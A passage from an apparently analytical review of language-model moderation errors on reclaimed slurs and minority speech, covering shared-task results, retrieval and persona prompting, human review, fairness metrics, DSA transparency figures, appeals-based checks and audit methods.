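Two teams tuned the threshold for labelling a post reclaimed. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, chose the one with the highest F1 on held-out posts. In Spanish, their system correctly labelled 77 of the 88 reclaimed posts but also labelled 132 others as reclaimed. HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, set a separate threshold for each language and reported that F1 rose by two to five points without retraining. In the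 organisers' results, however, the team's two English entries came last. Only 10% and 11% of the posts they labelled reclaimed were actually reclaimed, barely above the 9% expected from random labelling. This suggests that the underlying scores hardly separated reclaimed uses from other uses.

### Using the author's identity

In a second part of the competition, the Italian and Spanish systems could also use each author's profile biography. More than half of the systems entered in both parts did worse with the biographies, and no system's macro F1 rose by more than about .03. The organisers had expected biographies to help, because reclamation depends heavily on who is writing and contextual information had greatly improved results in an earlier EVALITA competition. Some teams blamed the poor results on uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

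Even some of the gains were partly trade-offs between the two errors. The winning Italian system, from the team LlaNa, recognised 11 more reclaimed posts with biographies than without, but wrongly labelled five more of the other posts as reclaimed. The Hate Busters' second Italian system gained about as much as any, but it recognised 24 fewer reclaimed posts and wrongly labelled 51 fewer of the others. A second system from the team MilaNLP improved on both counts.

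Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 guess from each tweet and its author's biography whether the author seemed affiliated with the LGBTQ community. They then trained a model on these guesses and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. In their own tests, macro F1 was lower with this addition than without it (.88 versus .90 in Italian, .64 versus .67 in Spanish), but neither difference was statistically significant.

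A platform that used this method would be guessing its users' sexuality. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification, and in a note with their code they say they do not endorse using the model to identify or expose LGBTQ users. Relying only on what people disclose avoids the guessing, but it gives the least protection to people who are not out and also misses people who don't mention their identity. For example, one Spanish tweet in the dataset reclaims a slur, but its author's biography gives only a profession and a city.

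People can also lie about who they are. Suppose a post containing a slur has a 50% chance of being abusive, and that 60% of people who reclaim the slur mention belonging to the group in their biographies, compared with 2% of abusers. If the poster's biography mentions belonging to the group, the chance of abuse falls to 3%, because the odds fall from 1 to .02/.60. If abusers learn that the biography protects them and 30% of them copy it, the chance is 33%. A platform that flags posts with at least a 20% chance of abuse would leave the post up in the first case and flag it in the second. Relying more on claimed identity therefore gives abusers more reason to lie about theirs. Even a true claim doesn't prove that a post is harmless, because members of a group can also use a slur to demean each other.

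### Similar examples and personas in the prompt

Worked examples in a prompt can reduce both errors if the examples resemble the post. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on Latent Hatred, the dataset of implicit hate. For each post, software retrieved eight examples from the labelled training posts. It normally chose examples about the same target group, but switched to those that shared the most words with the post if the same-group examples were too dissimilar and the model's stated reason merely quoted a few words.

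| Examples in the prompt | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 24% |
| Eight random posts | 32% | 24% |
| Eight with the most shared words | 26% | 25% |
| Eight chosen by the combined method | 23% | 22% |

Examples about the same target group may help because they include harmless posts that mention the group as well as hateful ones. They also show how this dataset's annotators separated the two, so a platform would need examples labelled under its own policy. The improvement is smaller than it looks for a real feed, since at a 5% base rate precision would rise only from about 11% to 15%. Kim and Lee did not test reclaimed slurs or dialect separately.

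Assigning the model a persona has a less useful effect. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) told four small models to answer as each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The test included 20,620 tweets that people had labelled either hate speech or merely offensive. Qwen2.5 7B gave different verdicts on 63% of these tweets as an "ESFP" and as an "ENFP", two types that differ in one of four traits. It leaned towards "hate speech" for every tweet as an ESFP, so it must have flagged about 37% as an ENFP.

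The personas did not reliably reproduce the judgements of the people they described. In a survey of 293 people, "Feeling" types labelled more texts as hate speech than "Thinking" types did, whereas in the models the "Thinking" trait increased confidence in that label. Yuan and colleagues did not test personas based on community membership, but their results are a reason to check both error rates before telling a model to answer as, for example, a Black or gay moderator.

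### Models trained on one community's decisions

A model can also be trained in local norms on the decisions of a community's own moderators. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 comments, half of them removed by moderators, from each of 15 popular Reddit communities. They trained small models separately for each community and compared them with larger models that were given only the comment, the one before it and the community's rules.

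The best small model, Mistral NeMo, had an average recall of 78%, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. Its false-positive rate was higher too, at about 22% against 13% (both calculated from accuracy and recall). By one simple test, a lower threshold for flagging does not fully explain the difference. If an operator flagged extra comments at random until GPT-4o's false-positive rate also reached 22%, its recall would rise only to about 50%. Adjusting a threshold on GPT-4o's scores might raise recall more than random flagging, but Zhan and colleagues asked it only for true-or-false answers.

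In a feed where 5% of comments break the rules, both models would have a precision of about 15%. The small model would catch far more violations but would flag about 25% of all comments, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Zhan and colleagues therefore suggest using small models to find comments for moderators to review, and large ones for automatic removal. At 15% precision, automatic removal would still take down more than five permitted comments for every real violation.

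None of the 15 communities was chosen because its members belong to a minority. The comments date from 2016 and 2017. In the debate forum r/changemyview, the small models missed some rule-breaking comments about gender fluidity that the large models caught. A model trained by a Black or LGBTQ community's moderators might learn which slurs its members reclaim, but it would also learn the moderators' prejudices. Zhan and colleagues warn that moderators could use such models against particular users or factions.

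### Human review of uncertain posts

A platform can also send uncertain posts to human reviewers, whose second judgement can reduce both kinds of error. If reviewers are always right and each review carries a loss of *r*, review has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *r* / *c*FN and 1 − *r* / *c*FP. With losses of 4 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful flag and 0.4 for a review, the platform should leave up posts with *p* below 0.1, flag those above 0.6 and review the rest.

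Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict which moderation verdicts were wrong. The second model used the first model's word probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. On about 900 verdicts by GPT-4o mini, this method sent 148 to reviewers at a reported cost of $38. The best simpler method sent 331 at $132, and using no reviewers cost $127.

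Those savings are overstated because the cost formula credits each caught error twice, first by leaving out its cost and then by subtracting that cost. The published scores imply that reviewers caught about 105 of the 150 errors. If each caught error were credited once, the total would be about $118 for the new method and $207 for the simpler one. The new method was much better at choosing verdicts to review, but it saved little compared with no review. In this study a review cost 64% as much as an error, so a review saved money only when the verdict was more likely wrong than right. The study also assigned the same cost to wrongful flags and misses.

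A conflict of values, as well as low confidence, may be a reason to ask for a review. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, prompted GPT-5.4 Nano to judge each of 1,000 posts from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. They sorted the posts by whether at least four of the five verdicts agreed and by how similar the written reasons were. They treated similar reasons with different verdicts as a sign of a conflict of values. In identifying the quarter of posts on which human annotators disagreed most, the method had an AUC of .72, compared with .66 for the split in votes alone and .61 for a single model's stated confidence.

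This could help with reclaimed slurs, on which members of the same community often disagree. But the method predicts disagreement among people rather than errors by the model, and one more reviewer's opinion cannot settle a disagreement. Reviewers who don't recognise African American English might also find a harmless post offensive, like the uninformed annotators in Sap and colleagues' experiment, and so confirm a wrongful flag.

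Reviewers who see only low-confidence verdicts also miss the errors that a model makes confidently. In Hu's benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on harmful items but badly overconfident on harmless ones, so many of its wrongful flags would never reach these reviewers.

### What each error costs

Both errors harm minority users. A wrongful flag can silence someone who is joking with friends, describing their life or reporting abuse. A missed abusive post leaves its targets exposed and can reach many readers. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report by the civil-society organisation ECNL, describes marginalised groups as disproportionately affected by both errors. Wanting to protect minority users is therefore not enough to decide between a high and a low threshold.

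The case for a high threshold is strongest when a flag leads to automatic removal. A user whose harmless post is removed has to explain it to the company that removed it in order to appeal, and may stop posting instead. Where abuse is rare, a low threshold can also produce many wrongful flags for each abusive post it catches. The case for a low threshold is that targets of abuse may also leave a platform or stop speaking, and a threat can do far more harm than delaying a joke. If a flag only puts a post in a review queue, a wrongful flag does less harm, so the same rule gives a lower threshold. ECNL recommends using language models to sort simple cases, offer second opinions and speed up appeals, rather than to remove content.

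To reduce wrongful flags, Meta announced in January 2025 that its automated systems would need higher confidence before removing content. The systems would scan only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and the company would wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations. These changes should reduce wrongful removals, but they leave more abuse up until someone, often its target, reports it.

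Meta also loosened its hate speech rules, for example by permitting users to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. The LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD objected that the changes gave people permission to target LGBTQ people and other marginalised groups. Unlike a higher threshold, a looser rule changes the reference labels. Posts that used to count as misses now count as correctly left up, so the measured miss rate can fall even though the people they insult still see them.

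## What an evaluation should report

Readers have to estimate the false-positive rates in Dorn and colleagues' test of reclaimed slurs from other figures, which are not fully consistent. They could have calculated the rates exactly if the paper had reported the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group.

Researchers already have those counts when they calculate precision and recall, so publishing them takes almost no extra work. The table lists ten things a moderation study should report and the misreading each one prevents.

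| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| The four counts and the base rate for each group | Taking a gap in precision for unequal treatment when the groups differ only in how many posts are harmful |
| False-positive and false-negative rates beside precision and recall | Assuming that a system with high precision rarely flags harmless posts |
| The always-flag baseline | Crediting a model with an F1 that flagging everything would match |
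| Precision recomputed for the base rate expected in use | Expecting the precision of a balanced test in a feed where abuse is rare |
| Results at several thresholds and with several prompts | Mistaking one poor setting for a limit of the model |
| Uncertainty intervals | Ranking systems on differences of a few posts |
| Who labelled the posts, under what instructions, and how far they disagreed | Counting a dispute within a community as an error by the system |
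| How researchers chose the posts | Applying an error rate from deliberately hard posts to ordinary speech |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Overlooking posts that the system never judged |
| Model version, settings and query dates | Applying an old result to a system that has since changed |

### Settings, refusals and dates

Small changes to a test can alter its result, as the answer format did for Mixtral's false-positive rate. Researchers can show this sensitivity by trying several reasonable prompts and reporting the whole spread of scores. If they report only the prompt that did best on the test posts, the score will be too high.

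An evaluation should also report the threshold. If researchers publish the system's score for every post, readers can work out the error rates at any threshold. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) includes the threshold in a short checklist for anyone deploying a language model in this kind of work, along with response time and cost per decision.

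Researchers should report how many harmful and how many harmless posts a model refused to judge, and state how they counted those refusals. Models do not refuse at random. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so dropping its refusals would remove many of the disputed posts. A platform's software also has to handle posts that get no verdict.

Wang and Song set a good example for reporting versions. They name each model they queried, give the two dates, and state that they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers vary less between runs. Dates matter even when the model's name stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the company's false positives for a very short time in late 2025.

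### An invented comparison of two communities

The next table reports one system's results on posts by two communities. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented results | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| True positives / false negatives | 240 / 60 | 80 / 20 |
| False positives / true negatives | 60 / 640 | 20 / 880 |
| Precision (95% interval) | 80% (75–84%) | 80% (71–87%) |
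| Recall (95% interval) | 80% (75–84%) | 80% (71–87%) |
| False-negative rate (95% interval) | 20% (16–25%) | 20% (13–29%) |
| False-positive rate (95% interval) | 8.6% (6.7–10.9%) | 2.2% (1.4–3.4%) |
| F1 / always-flag F1 | .80 / .46 | .80 / .18 |
| Precision if 5% of posts are harmful | 33% | 65% |
| Annotators' alpha | .45 | .70 |
| No verdict: harmful / harmless posts | 10 / 30 | 2 / 3 |

A harmless post from community A is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one from the other community, even though precision, recall and F1 are identical for both. Precision is equal despite the extra false flags because a larger share of community A's posts is harmful. A paper that published only those three metrics would suggest that the system treats the two communities alike.

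The difference in base rates could arise if the researchers found community A's posts by searching for slurs and drew community B's at random. If 5% of posts in both communities' real feeds were harmful, two-thirds of the flags in community A would be wrong, compared with about a third in community B. This assumes that the error rates stay the same in the real feeds, but they might not, since harmless posts containing slurs are probably harder to judge than community A's ordinary posts. A random sample from both communities would give a fairer comparison.

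The missing verdicts in the last row could also change the result. If the platform's software treats them as flags, community A's false-positive rate rises to 12.3% (90 of 730 harmless posts). If it leaves those posts up, the rate falls to 8.2%, but recall falls to 77%.

### Intervals for small samples

In QueerReclaimLex, GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the 15 harmful posts that showed an in-group author, a recall of .93. Another 15 posts of the same kind might have produced a different figure, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

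The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of posts and *z* = 1.96 for 95%, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 14/15 and *n* = 15, this gives .845 ± .143, or about .70 to .99, so the true recall could be mediocre or nearly perfect. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives .81 to 1.06. The upper limit is impossible because recall cannot exceed 1, and the lower limit is too high.

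A result of zero errors also needs an interval. A system that flags none of 50 harmless posts could still have a false-positive rate of about 7%. To measure a rate near 10% to within three percentage points, researchers need about 385 harmless posts from each group.

These formulas assume that the posts are independent, but versions of the same sentence template are not. The 15 harmful posts could come from as few as two templates, so even a range of .70 to .99 is probably too narrow. Wang and Song accounted for repeated templates by bootstrapping. They drew whole templates at random, with replacement, until they had a new set of the original size, then recalculated the result. They did this 2,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of results.

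Testing many groups also produces chance findings. Wang and Song made 28 comparisons for each type of error. With that many independent comparisons and no real differences, at least one 95% interval would exclude zero about 76% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how many comparisons they made, including those that showed no difference.

### Group measures based on AUC

For systems that return scores, researchers often use AUC to compare how reliably harmful posts outscore harmless ones in each group. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw proposed "pinned AUC" in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. A group's pinned AUC is the AUC on a mix of that group's posts and an equal number from the whole dataset.

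In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan and colleagues instead proposed three separate measures, each of which compares a different pair of categories:

- Subgroup AUC compares the group's harmful posts with its own harmless posts. A low value means that the system cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmful posts from everyone else with the group's harmless posts. A low value means that the group's harmless posts score as high as other people's abuse, which leads to wrongful flags.
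- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless posts from everyone else with the group's harmful posts. A low value means that the group's harmful posts score as low as other people's harmless ones, which leads to misses.

The original research concerned comments that mention a group, but the same formulas work for posts that a group writes.

Suppose a system scores a group's harmless posts at .7 and its harmful posts at .9, while everyone else's harmless posts score .2 and their harmful posts .6. Subgroup AUC is a perfect 1, because every harmful post from the group outscores every harmless one. BPSN AUC is 0, because the group's harmless posts all outscore other people's harmful posts. With a threshold of .5, the system catches every harmful post but also flags every harmless post from the group. With a threshold of .8, it flags none of the group's harmless posts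 but misses everyone else's harmful ones.

Pinned AUC combines these comparisons, so it depends on the base rate. If 10% of posts are harmful both in the group and in the rest of the mix, pinned AUC is .75 in this example. If half the group's posts are harmful, it rises to .94, although no score has changed. The same system could therefore look much fairer to a group only because the test included more harmful posts from that group.

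The AUC measures do not give the error rates at the threshold a platform uses. They also do not control for what the posts say, unlike Wang and Song's excess error, which compares identical sentences.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In the invented table, precision and recall are equal across communities but false-positive rates are not. No system could have avoided this with those base rates unless it made no wrongful flags. The precision formula can be rewritten, with *b* as the base rate, *R* as recall and *F* as the false-positive rate:

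precision / (1 − precision) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*R* / *F*]

The left side, the number of correct flags per wrong flag, is four for both communities. The first factor on the right is .43 for community A and .11 for community B, so *R*/*F* must be about 9.3 for A and 36 for B. Since recall is the same in both communities, the false-positive rates must differ.

If two groups have different base rates, a system cannot have the same precision, false-positive rate and false-negative rate for both, except in special cases such as when it makes no wrongful flags. Chouldechova derived this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about scores that predict reoffending.

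Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose each score equals the probability of harm in both groups, so that 70% of posts scored .7 are harmful in each. Then the two groups cannot have the same average score for harmful posts and also the same average score for harmless posts, unless harmful posts are equally common in both groups or the system predicts perfectly.

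Under these results, a system can still have the same false-positive and false-negative rates in both communities, in which case only its precision will differ. A platform that claims to treat groups equally should state which measure it equalised, because that choice determines which group the remaining difference disadvantages.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official EU language.

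*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for these reports. The template has rows for accuracy, precision and recall, but none for the false-positive rate, which appears only among optional examples for a written description. The instructions apply the three measures to "automatically removed content". Taken literally, that would make recall meaningless, because removed content includes none of the violating posts that the system missed.

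The template also has no rows for error rates by speaker group or target group. Its instructions ask platforms to describe in writing, "where possible", how errors vary between groups such as "demographic categories".

The breakdown by language is a poor substitute for one by demographic group. It could show that a system works worse in Maltese than in German, but it puts all English posts in one row, whatever their dialect. ECNL has recommended both that lawmakers make companies disclose accuracy rates and that companies test models across demographics. Of these, the DSA requires only the disclosure.

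A platform could make this comparison without recording every user's race or sexuality. It could run its system on a test set written and labelled by volunteers who had stated which group they belong to, and publish the counts.

### What the first reports contain

The first reports to use the template appeared in early 2026 and cover July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) promoted the template as an easy way to compare the volume of moderation across platforms, but the error figures are much harder to compare.

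Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures from eight platforms. If a platform measured accuracy (*A*), precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) on the same posts, the three figures also reveal the base rate:

base rate = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

The last column of the table divides the share of all posts that the system got wrong by the number of errors per harmful post, and gives ranges where rounding matters. A post is "harmful" here if it breaks the platform's rules or the law.

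| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | .96 | .52 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | .97 | .73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | .99 | .98 | .87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | .92 | .96 | .93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | .84 | .94 | .95 | impossible |
| TikTok | .918 | .976 | .938 | 95–98% |
| X | .988 | .998 | .987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | .989 | .864 | .0015 | about 1% |

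The implied base rates range from about 1% to over 95%, so the platforms cannot have measured the same thing. Violations were so rare on Facebook that its accuracy rounds to 100% even though it missed nearly half of them.

TikTok's figures have the opposite problem. If they come from a single set, nearly everything in it broke the rules, and the system wrongly flagged at least 40% of the few harmless items. The set may have been mostly content that TikTok already suspected of breaking the rules. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how the system treats ordinary harmless speech.

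Snapchat reported a precision of .94, a recall of .95 and an accuracy of .84, which cannot all describe the same set of posts. That precision and recall would produce an accuracy of about .90 even if the set contained no harmless posts that the system had left alone, and any such posts would raise it further.

YouTube's recall of .0015 means that its systems caught about one violation in 670. A system that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy on that set, 98.9%. YouTube's figures are approximate because it gave ranges instead of single values. It may also define a miss differently from the other platforms. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took against user content on its own initiative. If even half of those were correct automated flags, a recall of .0015 would imply ten billion violations in six months.

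A change in definition can also look like a change in performance. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. Its figure for the second half is 91.8%. The two figures may measure different things, so they are weak evidence that TikTok's moderation got worse.

The reports are also incomplete on language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported error figures for all 24 official languages, while X reported them for only seven. Their paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of its content.

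Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. Because most content is harmless, Meta's figure is close to an overall false-positive rate. It is not the share of removals that were wrong. If a platform removed 0.3% of all content, and its wrongful removals made up 0.1% of all content, a third of its removals would be mistakes.

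### Checking a platform's figures against appeals

Appeals offer a limited check on these figures. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the DSA. That 30% is not an error rate for all moderation, because users are probably more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong.

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), three Meta employees show how to use appeals without assuming that they are representative. If a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the same rules, it has conceded an error. The number of such reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals:

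precision ≤ 1 − (reversed removals / all removals)

Their example is a platform that makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 and has promised that at most 3% of removals will be wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong and the platform broke its promise. Some reversals may be acts of goodwill or rest on new evidence, but the platform still broke its promise unless these make up more than about 36% of reversals. A low number of reversals would not show that the platform kept its promise, because many people never appeal and a platform can reject valid appeals.

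The check works only if the platform set its target in advance, which the DSA does not require. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the rules do not define "accuracy". A platform could define it as the share of decisions it did not reverse on appeal, and then raise that figure by granting fewer appeals.

The method can also miss wrongful removals of minority speech, because a community will generate little evidence of them if its members rarely appeal or if the reviewers misread its dialect in the same way the system did. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method cannot detect discrimination.

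### Audits with few queries

Outside researchers can test a service directly, but a thorough audit may take millions of queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that estimates the difference in subgroup AUC between two groups with far fewer queries.

The auditor starts with a large pool of posts already labelled for harm and group, and sends a small sample to the service for scoring. BAFA then trains two small language models to imitate the service's scores closely, one while making the gap between groups as large as it can and the other while making it as small as it can. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then sends the service the posts on which the two models disagree most, retrains them on the new scores, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

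The table gives the average number of queries needed to bring the error in the estimated gap below a target. The comparison method, stratified sampling, draws posts at random from each group and label.

| System under audit | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | .02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | .05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | .02 | 340 | 1,748 |
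| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | .05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries, a factor of 41, came from a hate speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased by reversing labels on comments about marginalised groups, which produced a gap of about .14. With GPT-4.1-mini, whose gap was .02 to .045, BAFA needed about a fifth as many queries for the stricter target, but it did worse than the simpler methods for roughly the first 100 queries. That test also used biographies rather than moderation decisions, so the reduction for a language model that moderates posts is still unknown.

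BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the number of labels, because the whole pool must be labeled before the audit begins. For reclaimed slurs or dialect, finding community members to label thousands of posts may be harder than running the queries. The repeated training also takes considerable computing power.

The choice of measure is another limitation. In the example with scores of .7 and .9, a system had perfect subgroup AUC for a group and still flagged all of that group's harmless posts. An audit could therefore find no gap in subgroup AUC while one community suffered far more wrongful flags. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues suggest that the method could also work for gaps in false-positive rates at a fixed threshold, which would be more useful to the affected communities. They also warn that companies might audit only the measures on which they do well.
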